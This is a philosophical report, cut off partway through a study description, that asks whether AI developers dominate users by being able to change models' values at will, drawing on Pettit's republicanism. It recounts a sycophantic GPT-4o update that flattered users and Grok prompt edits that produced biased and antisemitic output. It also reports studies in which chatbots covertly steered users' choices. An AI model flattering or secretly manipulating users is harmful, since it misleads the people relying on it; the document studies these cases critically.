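# Are users dominated by AI developers who can change a model's values at will?

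## How can someone be unfree if nobody interferes with them?

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is dominated when another agent can interfere in their choices at will, even if that agent never does. The tradition is named after the ancient Roman republic and is unrelated to the American party. Roman writers contrasted the *liber*, or free citizen, with the *servus*, or slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. In the late twentieth century, the historian Quentin Skinner traced this idea of freedom through early modern Europe, and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed it into a contemporary political theory. Philosophers have since asked whether modern relationships such as marriage, employment and colonial rule resemble the one between master and slave.

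AI developers, the companies that train models and control the versions people use, may be a recent example of someone making others unfree without interfering with them. They can change how a model behaves, and many people now rely on these models at work and in private decisions. Most of these users couldn't name a time when a developer interfered with them. Whether that is enough to make them free depends on what freedom is, a question philosophers usually approach through a much older case.

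### The slave of a kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes a group of slaves whose master is generally well-meaning. The law lets him treat them as he pleases, and he could start whipping them tomorrow for no reason, but he mostly leaves them alone. Are the slaves free?

Isaiah Berlin defended what he called negative liberty, the best-known modern account of freedom, on which people are free so far as others do not obstruct their choices. A kindly master obstructs very little, so on this account his slaves are largely free, and freer than the slaves of a brutal master. A slave who learns to stay on his master's good side will suffer less interference over time, so his freedom will grow. He is better off, but only because he has become more skilled at living with his legal position, which has not changed.

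In the political version of the case, an empire gives its colonists no political rights but, for reasons of its own, hardly bothers to govern them. They revolt, win, and set up a government that passes more laws than the empire ever did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made them less free. Joseph Priestley, writing in 1769 about the lightly governed American colonies, instead judged the colonists' freedom by what England had the power to do to them. He argued that the power that let the people of England make the colonists pay one penny also let them make the colonists pay their last.

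Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that "domination" is only a roundabout way of describing how secure people are against interference. Republicans disagree, arguing that a very benevolent master still dominates his slaves even if they have every reason to expect him to leave them alone.

Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches the same conclusion by extending an argument of Berlin's. Thomas Hobbes had held that a hindrance takes away someone's freedom only if it stops them from doing what they want to do. Berlin rejected this view, apparently without recognising it as Hobbes's, because it implies that a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Freedom must therefore require every door to be open, including the doors a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit agrees but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who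 can shut the doors at his own discretion. Even if a doorkeeper leaves every door open, people go through only because he lets them. A slave who gets his master to leave the doors open by ingratiating himself is much like the prisoner who learns to like prison, and it is hard to see why anyone who denies that the prisoner has freed himself should accept that the slave has.

Someone can have this kind of power without being a slaveholder. Another of Pettit's examples is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Prospect's *Just freedom* describes her husband, Torvald, as denying her nothing but having tremendous power over her. As long as law and custom give him that power, Nora can do as she likes only with his permission, even if he regrets having the power.

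### Pettit's definition, in 1997 and in 2026

Most of the later literature works from the definition of domination that Pettit gave in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, and Gädeke (2020) starts from it in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* On this definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other could make. In 1996, Pettit had written "with impunity and at will" instead of "on an arbitrary basis". Hamilton (2025) quotes the older wording in *Digital Domination*, and it is perhaps easier to grasp. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) restates the account in reply to a critic, the philosopher Niko Kolodny, and explains what the terms of the definition mean.

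According to Gädeke, as long as one person has the capacity to interfere with another, the second depends on the first remaining benevolent, or at least indifferent, even if no interference ever happens. The capacity must be ready for use, and Pettit adds that its holder must know about it, because an agent with no idea that it could interfere is not, strictly speaking, able to. He doesn't require the other person to know. Someone may discover only years later that another person had this power over them, and they would be right to conclude that they had been less free than they thought.

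Pettit treats a choice as a set of options that are up to the person, say X, Y and Z. Another agent *interferes* by removing one of these options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Running over the bicycle and destroying it removes the owner's option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option.

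Penalties count as replacement. Speaking one's mind and keeping one's job is a different option from speaking one's mind and losing it, so an employer who fires people for speaking has taken the original option away. A reward that the person can refuse doesn't count, because it adds an option and leaves the others in place. Misrepresentation includes manipulation as well as lying. Accidents aren't interference, because Pettit takes interference to be something an agent does knowingly. Hamilton gives the example of a passenger who takes a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro without knowing she wants it. He spoils her plan, but she has no complaint about her freedom.

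The word most likely to mislead is *arbitrary*, which Pettit uses as a description meaning roughly "unchecked". In recent years he has often preferred "uncontrolled". A power is arbitrary when its use depends on the will of whoever holds it, even if the holder would only ever use it well. The word does not mean unjust, nor does it mean random, since a slave who can predict his master perfectly is still a slave. Pettit warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference, because the second phrase sounds like an accusation.

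So powerful people's own good resolutions cannot be the check on their power. If they could, a kindly master would free his slaves just by deciding never to whip them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans deny that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination. Pettit has asked for external checks that take away the powerful's option of interfering or stop them from considering it.

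Still, domination comes in degrees. In his handbook chapter, Pettit lists several ways it can vary, such as whether the power rests on a passing opportunity or a lasting advantage, how heavy a penalty its holder could impose, and how difficult or risky it would be for the holder to impose it. So the useful question about a relationship is often how much domination it involves, and over what.

### Which choices matter, and how much protection is enough

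On this definition, much domination will be trivial. A friend who always picks the restaurant, for example, has some power over where everyone eats. In the 2026 paper, Pettit therefore distinguishes the domination of a choice, which may always be somewhat bad, from the domination of a person, which is clearly objectionable. A person is dominated when the power extends to what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living as an equal in a given society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, getting access to material resources and entering contracts.

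The basic liberties have to be choices that everyone can exercise at once, so nobody has a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they like. They are also general. Pettit calls the liberty to communicate what one thinks an "upstream" liberty, from which the liberty to send any particular message flows, within the limits that other people's liberties set. The list also changes with culture and technology, so a Roman citizen needed different liberties to live as a free person than someone needs in a modern, technologically advanced society.

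Complete protection from other people in these choices is impossible, and Pettit thinks it is unnecessary. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from those others' power to interfere. Whether there is good reason depends on the situation, judged by local standards, rather than on how someone happens to react. A timid person is therefore not unfree just because they cringe before someone who has no hold over them, nor does a defiant employee become free by staring down a boss who could ruin them.

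Protection can come from social norms or a powerful person's fear of disgrace instead of law, if these are clearly enough to keep a power from being used. Pettit sees no need to guard against interference whose penalties are trivial. The test also doesn't require equal wealth or influence. Someone who travels by private jet and someone who travels by bus can still meet as equals if neither has a hold over the other.

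### Interference without domination

If domination can exist without interference, interference can also exist without domination. Republicans need this to be true, because otherwise every law would make people less free, as Jeremy Bentham thought coercive laws did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Pettit of interference without domination. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. That evening she pleads and he refuses. Bob interferes with Andrea because he takes away an option she wants at that moment. But he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions, not his own will, and answers to her for how he carries them out.

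Pettit thinks a state can stand to its citizens in something like Bob's position. States constantly interfere with people through taxes, prohibitions and punishments, but they need not dominate anyone if citizens share equally in an effective system of control over what the state does. That system would include elections, constitutional limits that stop officials from singling people out, and ways to challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and in the streets. Some decisions will still go against people. If the government decides to build a prison next to someone's house, Pettit asks whether the neighbour has good reason to see the decision as tough luck, something the system would have produced by working properly, without any ill will towards them. If so, the state has interfered with the neighbour without dominating them.

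Republican theorists disagree about what it takes to check a power. Frank Lovett, who has written with Pettit, has argued that publicly known and reliably enforced rules are enough, even if the powerful wrote them for their own benefit. Pettit holds that the people subject to the power must control it. A code of conduct with an independent enforcer could therefore end an arbitrary power on Lovett's view, but on Pettit's it would matter who could amend the code.

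A similar point applies to private power. An employer who can legally fire someone for speaking out at election time dominates that employee, even if the employer has never fired anyone and never would. Employment law that forbids such dismissals removes that power, or at least discourages its use, so it makes the employee freer while restricting the employer.

The employer in that example could be a company. A dominator must have a will, and Pettit argues that collective bodies have one in the relevant sense. In his view, an organisation that forms judgments about its circumstances and plans accordingly is an agent, and it can have the power to interfere just as an individual can. His examples of such asymmetries of power include corporations and consumers, employers and employees, and wardens and prisoners. Kolodny holds that only another human being can rank above a person, but he too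 grants that collective bodies can have wills.

A company can dominate someone without behaving badly. The complaint may be better directed at the state, whose laws left the company's power unchecked. Pettit warns against treating every such complaint as an indictment, and his warning applies to AI companies too.

### From masters to models

The AI model behind a chat assistant is a very large mathematical function that produces text in reply to text. *Model values* are the dispositions, formed in training, that determine what a model helps with, refuses, recommends and presents as true or reasonable. For example, a model will help with a tax return but refuse to help with a poison, and it will treat some claims as settled and others as open to debate. The term implies nothing about whether the model cares about anything.

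The developer sets the assistant's values, though imperfectly. Its staff decide what conduct to encourage in training and write the assistant's standing instructions. Much also comes from the text the model was trained on, which no single person chose. A user can ask the assistant to be brief or to argue the other side, but only within the limits the developer sets.

Republican writing about AI has so far concentrated on other technology, such as the digital advertising and social media that Hamilton discusses. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that targeted ads on his other devices will give away the surprise. No advertiser has done anything to him yet, but he is already changing his behavior because of what their systems could do. Hamilton argues that people in this position lack "antipower", Pettit's term for having power in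 return over those who have power over them.

Hamilton also discusses an opposing argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, that an algorithm has no will and so cannot dominate anyone. Replacing a moody official with an algorithm, they argue, might even leave people freer. But they acknowledge that if a bank decides on loans by algorithm, its customers need some way to contest the results, or the algorithm may transmit the will of the people who made it. The rest of this report therefore treats the developer as the possible dominator and the model as the means by which the developer could interfere.

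Maria, a hypothetical tenants' adviser, has used the same AI assistant every working day for two years. She uses it to draft letters to landlords, check her understanding of housing rules, and think through which of a client's options to pursue. It has never refused her a request or misled her. By Berlin's standard, she is entirely free in relation to the developer because it has never obstructed her.

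Her situation is nothing like slavery in gravity. What it may share with the kindly master's household is the structure, a record free of interference alongside a power to interfere. The republican argument that it does share this, and that something is owed to Maria as a result, runs as follows:

1. The developer can change the model's values at will.
2. Some of the changes it could make would interfere with Maria's choices.
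3. Those choices are among her basic liberties.
4. Neither exit nor any check restrains the developer.
5. So the developer dominates Maria now.
6. Domination of this kind is a form of subjection, and it gives Maria a claim to a say over the model's values.

*Exit* in step 4 means being able to stop using the model and reach the same ends by other means without unreasonable expense or difficulty. A check could be a law, a regulator, or contestability, which means that people subject to a power can challenge its use with a real prospect of changing it. The word *now* in step 5 makes the claim distinctively republican. If the first four steps hold and Pettit is right about unused power, Maria has grounds for complaint before any bad update, because her good fortune already depends on another's goodwill.

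Step 6 requires more than Pettit's definition. *Subjection* means being under someone's power in a way that may ground a claim to a say in how that power is used, and philosophers have proposed tests for it other than domination. Someone could accept everything up to step 5 and conclude only that Maria is owed protection, just as employment law protects a worker from being fired for her opinions without giving her a vote on the company's plans.

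## What can a developer change in a model that people already use?

The argument about Maria begins with the claim that the developer can change the model's values at will. Part of this is clearly true. Her assistant runs on the developer's computers, so whichever version the developer is running that day answers her messages, and she can't decline an update. It is less clear that the developer can make changes *at will*, because developers have several times changed a model and got results that nobody at the company seems to have wanted.

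A developer can retrain the model or rewrite the document that sets out how the model should behave. It can send a user's messages to a different model, or withdraw a model. It can also edit the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, which users normally don't see.

### Retraining the model

In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

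To make such an update, OpenAI's staff start with a base model already trained on a large body of text, and train it further on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes responses, the training software scores them, and each round of adjustment makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the final model behaves. In April OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It now believes that this and some other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself, together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

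OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A company could therefore change how an adviser spoke to a very large number of people in about a day, and reverse the change about as quickly.

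Training and testing a change before release is the slow and expensive part. Even that is fairly routine. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. Peter (2025) points out in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* that adjusting an existing model's values costs much less than training a new model from scratch.

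OpenAI alone decided to release the update. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company gave their response more weight. It didn't announce the change because it expected the change to be subtle, and the model kept its name. People noticed anyway because the flattery was blatant. If the retrained model had instead become a little quicker to advise tenants to settle with their landlords, Maria would have had little chance of noticing, because she sees one conversation at a time and has no copy of the old version to compare. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, but it also decides whether to keep that promise.

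### Rewriting the specification

Some developers write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its document a constitution and published a new, much longer one in January 2026.

Rewriting the document that describes a model's values takes little effort. If the developer publishes the new version, anyone can compare it with the old one, which makes this the most visible change a developer can make. But the new wording has little effect on a model already in use until staff train or instruct the model to follow it, and much of it can fail to carry over into the model's behavior.

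In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes how a developer trains a model with a constitution. One copy of the model writes two responses to the same request, and another copy ranks them against the constitution's principles. The developer then uses many such rankings to train the model towards the kind of response that ranked higher. Lazar calls Claude's first constitution a "charming hodgepodge". Its sources included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and its principles overlapped and had no order of priority. He concludes that the model itself did much of the interpreting of these principles, without human input. If so, Anthropic could not have been sure how changing one clause would affect Claude's answers.

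The GPT-4o episode is further evidence that a model's behaviour can differ from its published specification. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time, but OpenAI still trained a sycophantic model. A developer could also change a model's behaviour without changing the published text. So Maria could read every version of the specification and learn the developer's stated aims, which is useful, but she still wouldn't know how her assistant will behave tomorrow.

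### Swapping one model for another

A developer who wants different behaviour doesn't have to alter a model at all. It can put another one in its place.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that users got no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost the old models, and its existing GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. Instead of asking most users to choose a model, OpenAI now used software called a router to choose one for each request, depending on what the user had written.

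Routing is the quickest of these changes for users, because the model can differ from one message to the next. It is also easy to miss, since users can only guess which model is answering unless the developer shows them. Willison noted that routing made responses much less predictable, and that the AI commentator Ethan Mollick was already recommending phrases such as "think harder" to improve the chance of reaching the version called GPT-5 Thinking. The router provoked its own backlash, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

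OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was obvious to users. Some had relied on the model for creative work, others for company or for help with anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes users cancelling their subscriptions in protest. Within about a day, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for paying users and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Four days later, he promised "plenty of notice" of any future withdrawal.

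On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. Its reasons were that it had built some of what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts this at about 100,000 people. That figure assumes 100 million daily users, which may be low, as ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users the previous summer. These people protested too, and during a live podcast with Altman, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. This time OpenAI went ahead, and in March it also withdrew the GPT-5.1 models, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records. All of these models remained available through the API, the paid connection that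 programmers use to build products on a model.

Withdrawing an old model saves the developer the cost of running it. Altman explained in August that GPT-4.5, an older model, would be available only to subscribers on the most expensive tier because it needed so much computing. Withdrawal is also the only change whose immediate result the developer can be sure of, because the old model will stop answering. But it can't change one value and leave the others alone, since users get the replacement's whole character whether they want it or not.

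Some of what users disliked in the newer models was there to protect them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports complaints about added safeguards that check for signs of health problems and discourage the kind of attachment people had formed to GPT-4o. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, so withdrawing it may have been a good decision. That does little to answer the republican argument, because a power used well can still be unchecked. Protesters got Altman to change his mind in August but not in February, and both times the decision was OpenAI's.

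### Editing the system prompt

The system prompt is text, so editing it takes minutes and costs almost nothing. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, says that a single sentence can fundamentally change how AI systems respond to people. Most of the public evidence on such edits comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers questions on his social network X.

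In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it display its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, wrote that an employee had added the instruction thinking it would help. He also wrote that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

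In mid-May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. On 15 May xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the edit, promised stricter review and said it would start publishing Grok's system prompts.

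The July episode began with a change that xAI did authorise. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok repeated the views of "legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions that Grok should assume media viewpoints were biased and should not shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline for a time, and Musk said it had been too eager to please users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised a few days later and blamed "deprecated code" that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. According to xAI, the fault was in the instructions and the underlying model was sound.

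These edits came to light because they went so badly wrong, and a more careful edit might have gone unnoticed. xAI deserves some credit for publishing Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders see what the company is asking for. But when xAI explained the July episode, it quoted a sentence from the faulty prompt that Willison could not find in the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and a record kept that way includes only the changes that the developer remembers, or chooses, to add.

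### Governing people through a model

Companies usually describe work on a model's values as a way of controlling the model. Lazar thinks this is slightly misleading, because the work controls what users can do. When a developer trains Claude not to explain how to make a bomb, the developer takes an option away from the person who asks. Lazar says that models like Claude and ChatGPT govern their users, meaning that they determine the norms for what people can do with them, within limits the developer sets.

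Lazar contrasts this with government by law. Someone who disagrees with a law can break it and risk the penalty, but a user can't disobey a model's refusal, because the model doesn't produce the text. (They may find another way to get it, which is a question about exit.) Lazar calls this *intermediary* power. It determines from within what an activity can consist of, whereas a law sets limits from outside.

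Intermediary power predates computers. A matchmaker has it over a few people at a time, and a language has it over everyone who speaks it, but nobody can change a language by deciding to. Lazar's central observation is that computer systems which stand between people combine the reach of a language with the responsiveness of a matchmaker. A system that structures the lives of billions can change "at a single individual's whim". His example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that it spread less politically polarising material.

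The News Feed is not a language model, so that example alone can't show that one person could do the same to Claude or ChatGPT. Grok is a closer example. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his own preoccupations, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports.

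In a second essay, *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) gives three measures of how much a power matters: how strongly it affects each person, how much of their life it covers, and how many people one holder has power over. The developer of Maria's assistant would probably score modestly on the first, because it can affect the advice she gets but she can still ignore that advice. It would score higher on the second the more of her work she does with the assistant. AI companies stand out on the third, and Lazar notes that a small influence on each of many people can add up to something like the power to swing a close election.

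Lazar doesn't accept the republican account of freedom. He prefers to ask how likely wrongful interference is, and he thinks we neither can nor should eliminate the mere possibility of it. His description of the power can be right even if Pettit is wrong about what makes it objectionable. Kreuder (2025) does draw the republican conclusion in *Grok, Is This True?*. He argues that a few small edits greatly changed what Grok produced, so people who rely on such a tool depend on the preferences of those who can edit it, even if they never do.

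### How much control does "at will" require?

Kreuder's example is awkward for his argument. It shows that xAI could change Grok drastically in a weekend, but by the company's own account, the result wasn't what it intended. A critic could say that a developer who tries to make a chatbot blunter and gets "MechaHitler" hasn't shown much power to change a model as it likes.

A test by the New York Times supports this objection better than a single fiasco does. The newspaper put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under xAI's successive system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such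 as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably didn't want any answers to move left. He has blamed Grok's leanings on the internet, where he thinks left-wing writing far outweighs right-wing writing. Whether or not he is right about the proportions, a model learns a great deal from text that its developer didn't write, and a few lines of instruction can't wholly override it.

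Peter says companies have only "limited command" over what their models produce. Lazar goes further. Nobody can formally guarantee how such a model will behave, and he says that when its makers can't foresee and control its decisions, the model itself exercises power over users alongside them. He adds that this doesn't make the model morally responsible for anything.

I think the objection runs together two things that "at will" can mean.

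Changing a model's values "at will" can mean that nobody else has to agree to the change, or that the change comes out as planned. The republican definition of domination is mainly about whether anyone else has to agree. A master who often fails to get the result he intends still has his slaves at his mercy, and they might reasonably fear him more. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release the flattering version of GPT-4o or to withdraw it.

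Control still matters. On Pettit's account, interference must be knowing, so a bias that arose during training, and that no one at the company has noticed, is closer to an accident than to an exercise of power. It may harm Maria without showing that she is under anyone's will. This changes once the developer finds out. From the Sunday when OpenAI's staff recognised that GPT-4o was flattering users, every further day of flattery would have been their choice, because they had the old version ready to restore. It would be harder to call it their choice if they had had no way to fix it.

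How much precision a developer needs also depends on what it wants to do. Withdrawing a model takes no precision. Telling Grok to disregard sources critical of two named men took one instruction, which worked until users found it. Moving a model's politics in one direction on every subject, without side effects, is much harder, and xAI had not managed it by July 2025. That evidence is more than a year old, and Peter expects that companies may get better at controlling their models. For now, the claim that developers can change a model's values at will is well supported for blunt changes and some narrow ones, but weaker for broad changes of outlook that must be precise.

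### Whose will is it?

So far "the developer" has meant the company, which seems correct for OpenAI's sycophancy update. Testers, trial results and managers all influenced a decision that OpenAI describes as its own. Pettit counts this kind of organisation as an agent.

At xAI it's harder to separate the company from its owner. The answer Musk promised to fix by morning did change. But Fortune (2025) found it unclear whether he was driving the changes to Grok's prompt in July, and Babuschkin denied that Musk had any part in February's. AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, asked Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, whether humans should colonise Mars. It first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject, then gave his opinion as its main answer. The researcher Jeremy Howard got similar behaviour when he asked about Israel and Palestine. This doesn't show that anyone designed Grok to defer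 to Musk. But if a model does consult its owner's posts, he can change some of its answers just by posting, without asking an engineer to do anything.

Employees can also change a model, at least briefly. By xAI's account, the people who made the February and May edits to Grok acted without proper approval. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff responsible in May. Users were exposed to the decisions of anyone inside xAI who could get past the review, as well as to the company's own. That is worse for users, even if these cases may suggest that xAI had less power over Grok than it seemed to have. Stricter review would help with rogue employees, but it wouldn't constrain the people who run the review and can rewrite its rules.

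Governments may also want to influence how a model behaves. Peter mentions Trump's executive order to free AI from "ideological bias", and reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, follows Chinese censorship guidelines. Meta announced that its model would accommodate American conservatism better than earlier versions, which some people saw as Zuckerberg's attempt to please the administration. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

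These are different kinds of influence. Turkey restricted what people could see and left the model as it was. In Meta's case, the government may not have asked for anything, and outsiders have only guessed at the motive. DeepSeek comes closest to a state deciding what a model will say, but even there the evidence is second-hand. If an official can privately pressure a developer, the developer keeps its power over users and the official can use it too. By contrast, on Pettit's view, a public law that citizens control could check the developer without replacing it with a new master.

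## Would changing a model's values interfere with a user's choices?

Most of the changes a developer could make to Maria's assistant wouldn't affect her freedom. If it became chattier or stopped using bullet points, she might be annoyed, but she would have the same choices as before. Step 2 of the argument requires a change that removes, replaces or misrepresents one of her options, or threatens to. Step 3 requires that the choice be important.

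Suppose the developer is considering three updates. The first would make the assistant openly refuse to draft complaints against landlords. The second would make it keep drafting them, but badly and without telling the user. The third would make it present housing law as more favorable to landlords than it is. A developer could attempt any of these changes with a few lines in the system prompt.

### Refusing, sabotaging and misleading

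An open refusal is the weakest case of interference, even though it plainly removes something Maria could do last week. Whether that loss counts depends on the baseline, the situation with which hers is compared. She is worse off than last week but no worse off than in her working life before chatbots, since she can still write the letter herself. Kolodny thinks that interfering with someone, other than by invading their body or property, comes down to leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to, and Pettit says his own view is not very different. So whether the refusal interferes with Maria depends on what she is entitled to, and it isn't obvious that a company owes anyone complaint letters. A solicitor who stops taking tenancy cases doesn't interfere with the tenants she turns away. Maria's complaint would be stronger if the developer had sold her a year's subscription on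 the promise of such letters, or if tenants had no other way to complain. Even then, she would know that the model had refused and could make other arrangements that afternoon.

Secretly bad drafting is closer to interference. For Pettit, raising the risk that an option will turn out badly is enough to replace it with a different one. Sending a landlord a complaint that omits the dates on which the tenant reported the damp is a different and worse option than sending one that will probably succeed. But Pettit counts writing to a newspaper by post and writing to it by email as the same option if the writer doesn't care which she uses. By the same reasoning, changing the style of Maria's letter leaves her option as it was unless the change makes the letter more likely to fail.

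The developer misleads Maria if it presents a bad letter as its best work, even if it owed her no letter at all. So it can't defend itself by raising the baseline objection again and saying that nobody promised her good letters. If Maria had known about the drop in quality, she would have written the letter herself. By hiding it, the developer misrepresents her option as well as replacing it.

Misstating the law is the clearest interference. Suppose the assistant tells Maria that the deadline for challenging an eviction has passed, when her client still has two weeks. The law still allows the challenge, but neither of them knows that, so the client starts packing. This is interference even if the developer didn't owe Maria any legal advice, just as a passer-by who doesn't owe a stranger directions still interferes with her journey if he deliberately sends her the wrong way.

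Slanted advice is harder to judge when every sentence in it is true. The assistant could describe the landlord's defences at length and mention the tenant's remedies only in passing. Manipulation counts as misrepresentation, so slanted advice can be misrepresentation even if it contains no falsehood. But no presentation is perfectly neutral. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, points out that any assistant must choose which framings, examples or arguments to present. The baseline problem therefore returns in a milder form, because we have to ask what a fair answer would look like. I think the best guide is what the developer knows and hides. If it tilts the advice on purpose and lets Maria assume that the advice is impartial, it misrepresents her client's options. It is much less serious if the developer has honestly tried to be fair and Maria disagrees with the balance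 it struck.

Threats are the least likely form of interference here. If a developer announced that its critics would get a weaker model, it would interfere with their speech even if it never carried out the threat. None of Maria's three updates involves a threat.

Carter and Kramer define interference more narrowly than Pettit does, counting only acts that prevent someone from doing something. The misled client can still file her challenge, so their view reverses the order of the cases, and the refusal is the only update that might qualify as interference. This is hard to accept, because a landlord who lies about the deadline can get a tenant out without changing the locks. Philippe Van Parijs instead broadens Pettit's definition by dropping the requirement that interference be knowing. On his view, even a bias that no one at the company has noticed could interfere with Maria.

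### What hidden instructions do to people's choices

A power to misrepresent options would matter little if people saw through the misrepresentation or ignored it. Several research teams have slanted chatbots and measured how people responded after talking to them.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to Maria's situation, although its participants were only choosing an e-book to read. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a title from a real catalogue, to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others chatted with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

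Of the people who used the search page, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. When the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8 per cent, not a statistically significant increase. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one. Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books made little difference, as 55.5 per cent still chose one.

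In the version most relevant to Maria, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. 40.7 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6 per cent reported noticing any bias. Hiding the intent lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by about 20 percentage points, so a developer who wanted to steer people secretly might have to accept a weaker effect. But that share was still nearly twice the rate for the search page, and most people would not know there was anything to complain about.

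Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. About a third kept the book, and persuaded readers did so at roughly the same rate as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so most of those who had kept it still wanted it. Perhaps the chatbot had led them to books they liked, which would make the steering less harmful. It would be no less an interference, because on Pettit's account misrepresenting a choice to someone interferes with it even if they end up content.

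*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's political bias can change people's political opinions. The 299 participants were Americans, divided almost equally between Democrats and Republicans. Each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now very old OpenAI model, without knowing that the versions differed. The researchers created the versions by adding hidden text to each message, which works much like a system prompt.

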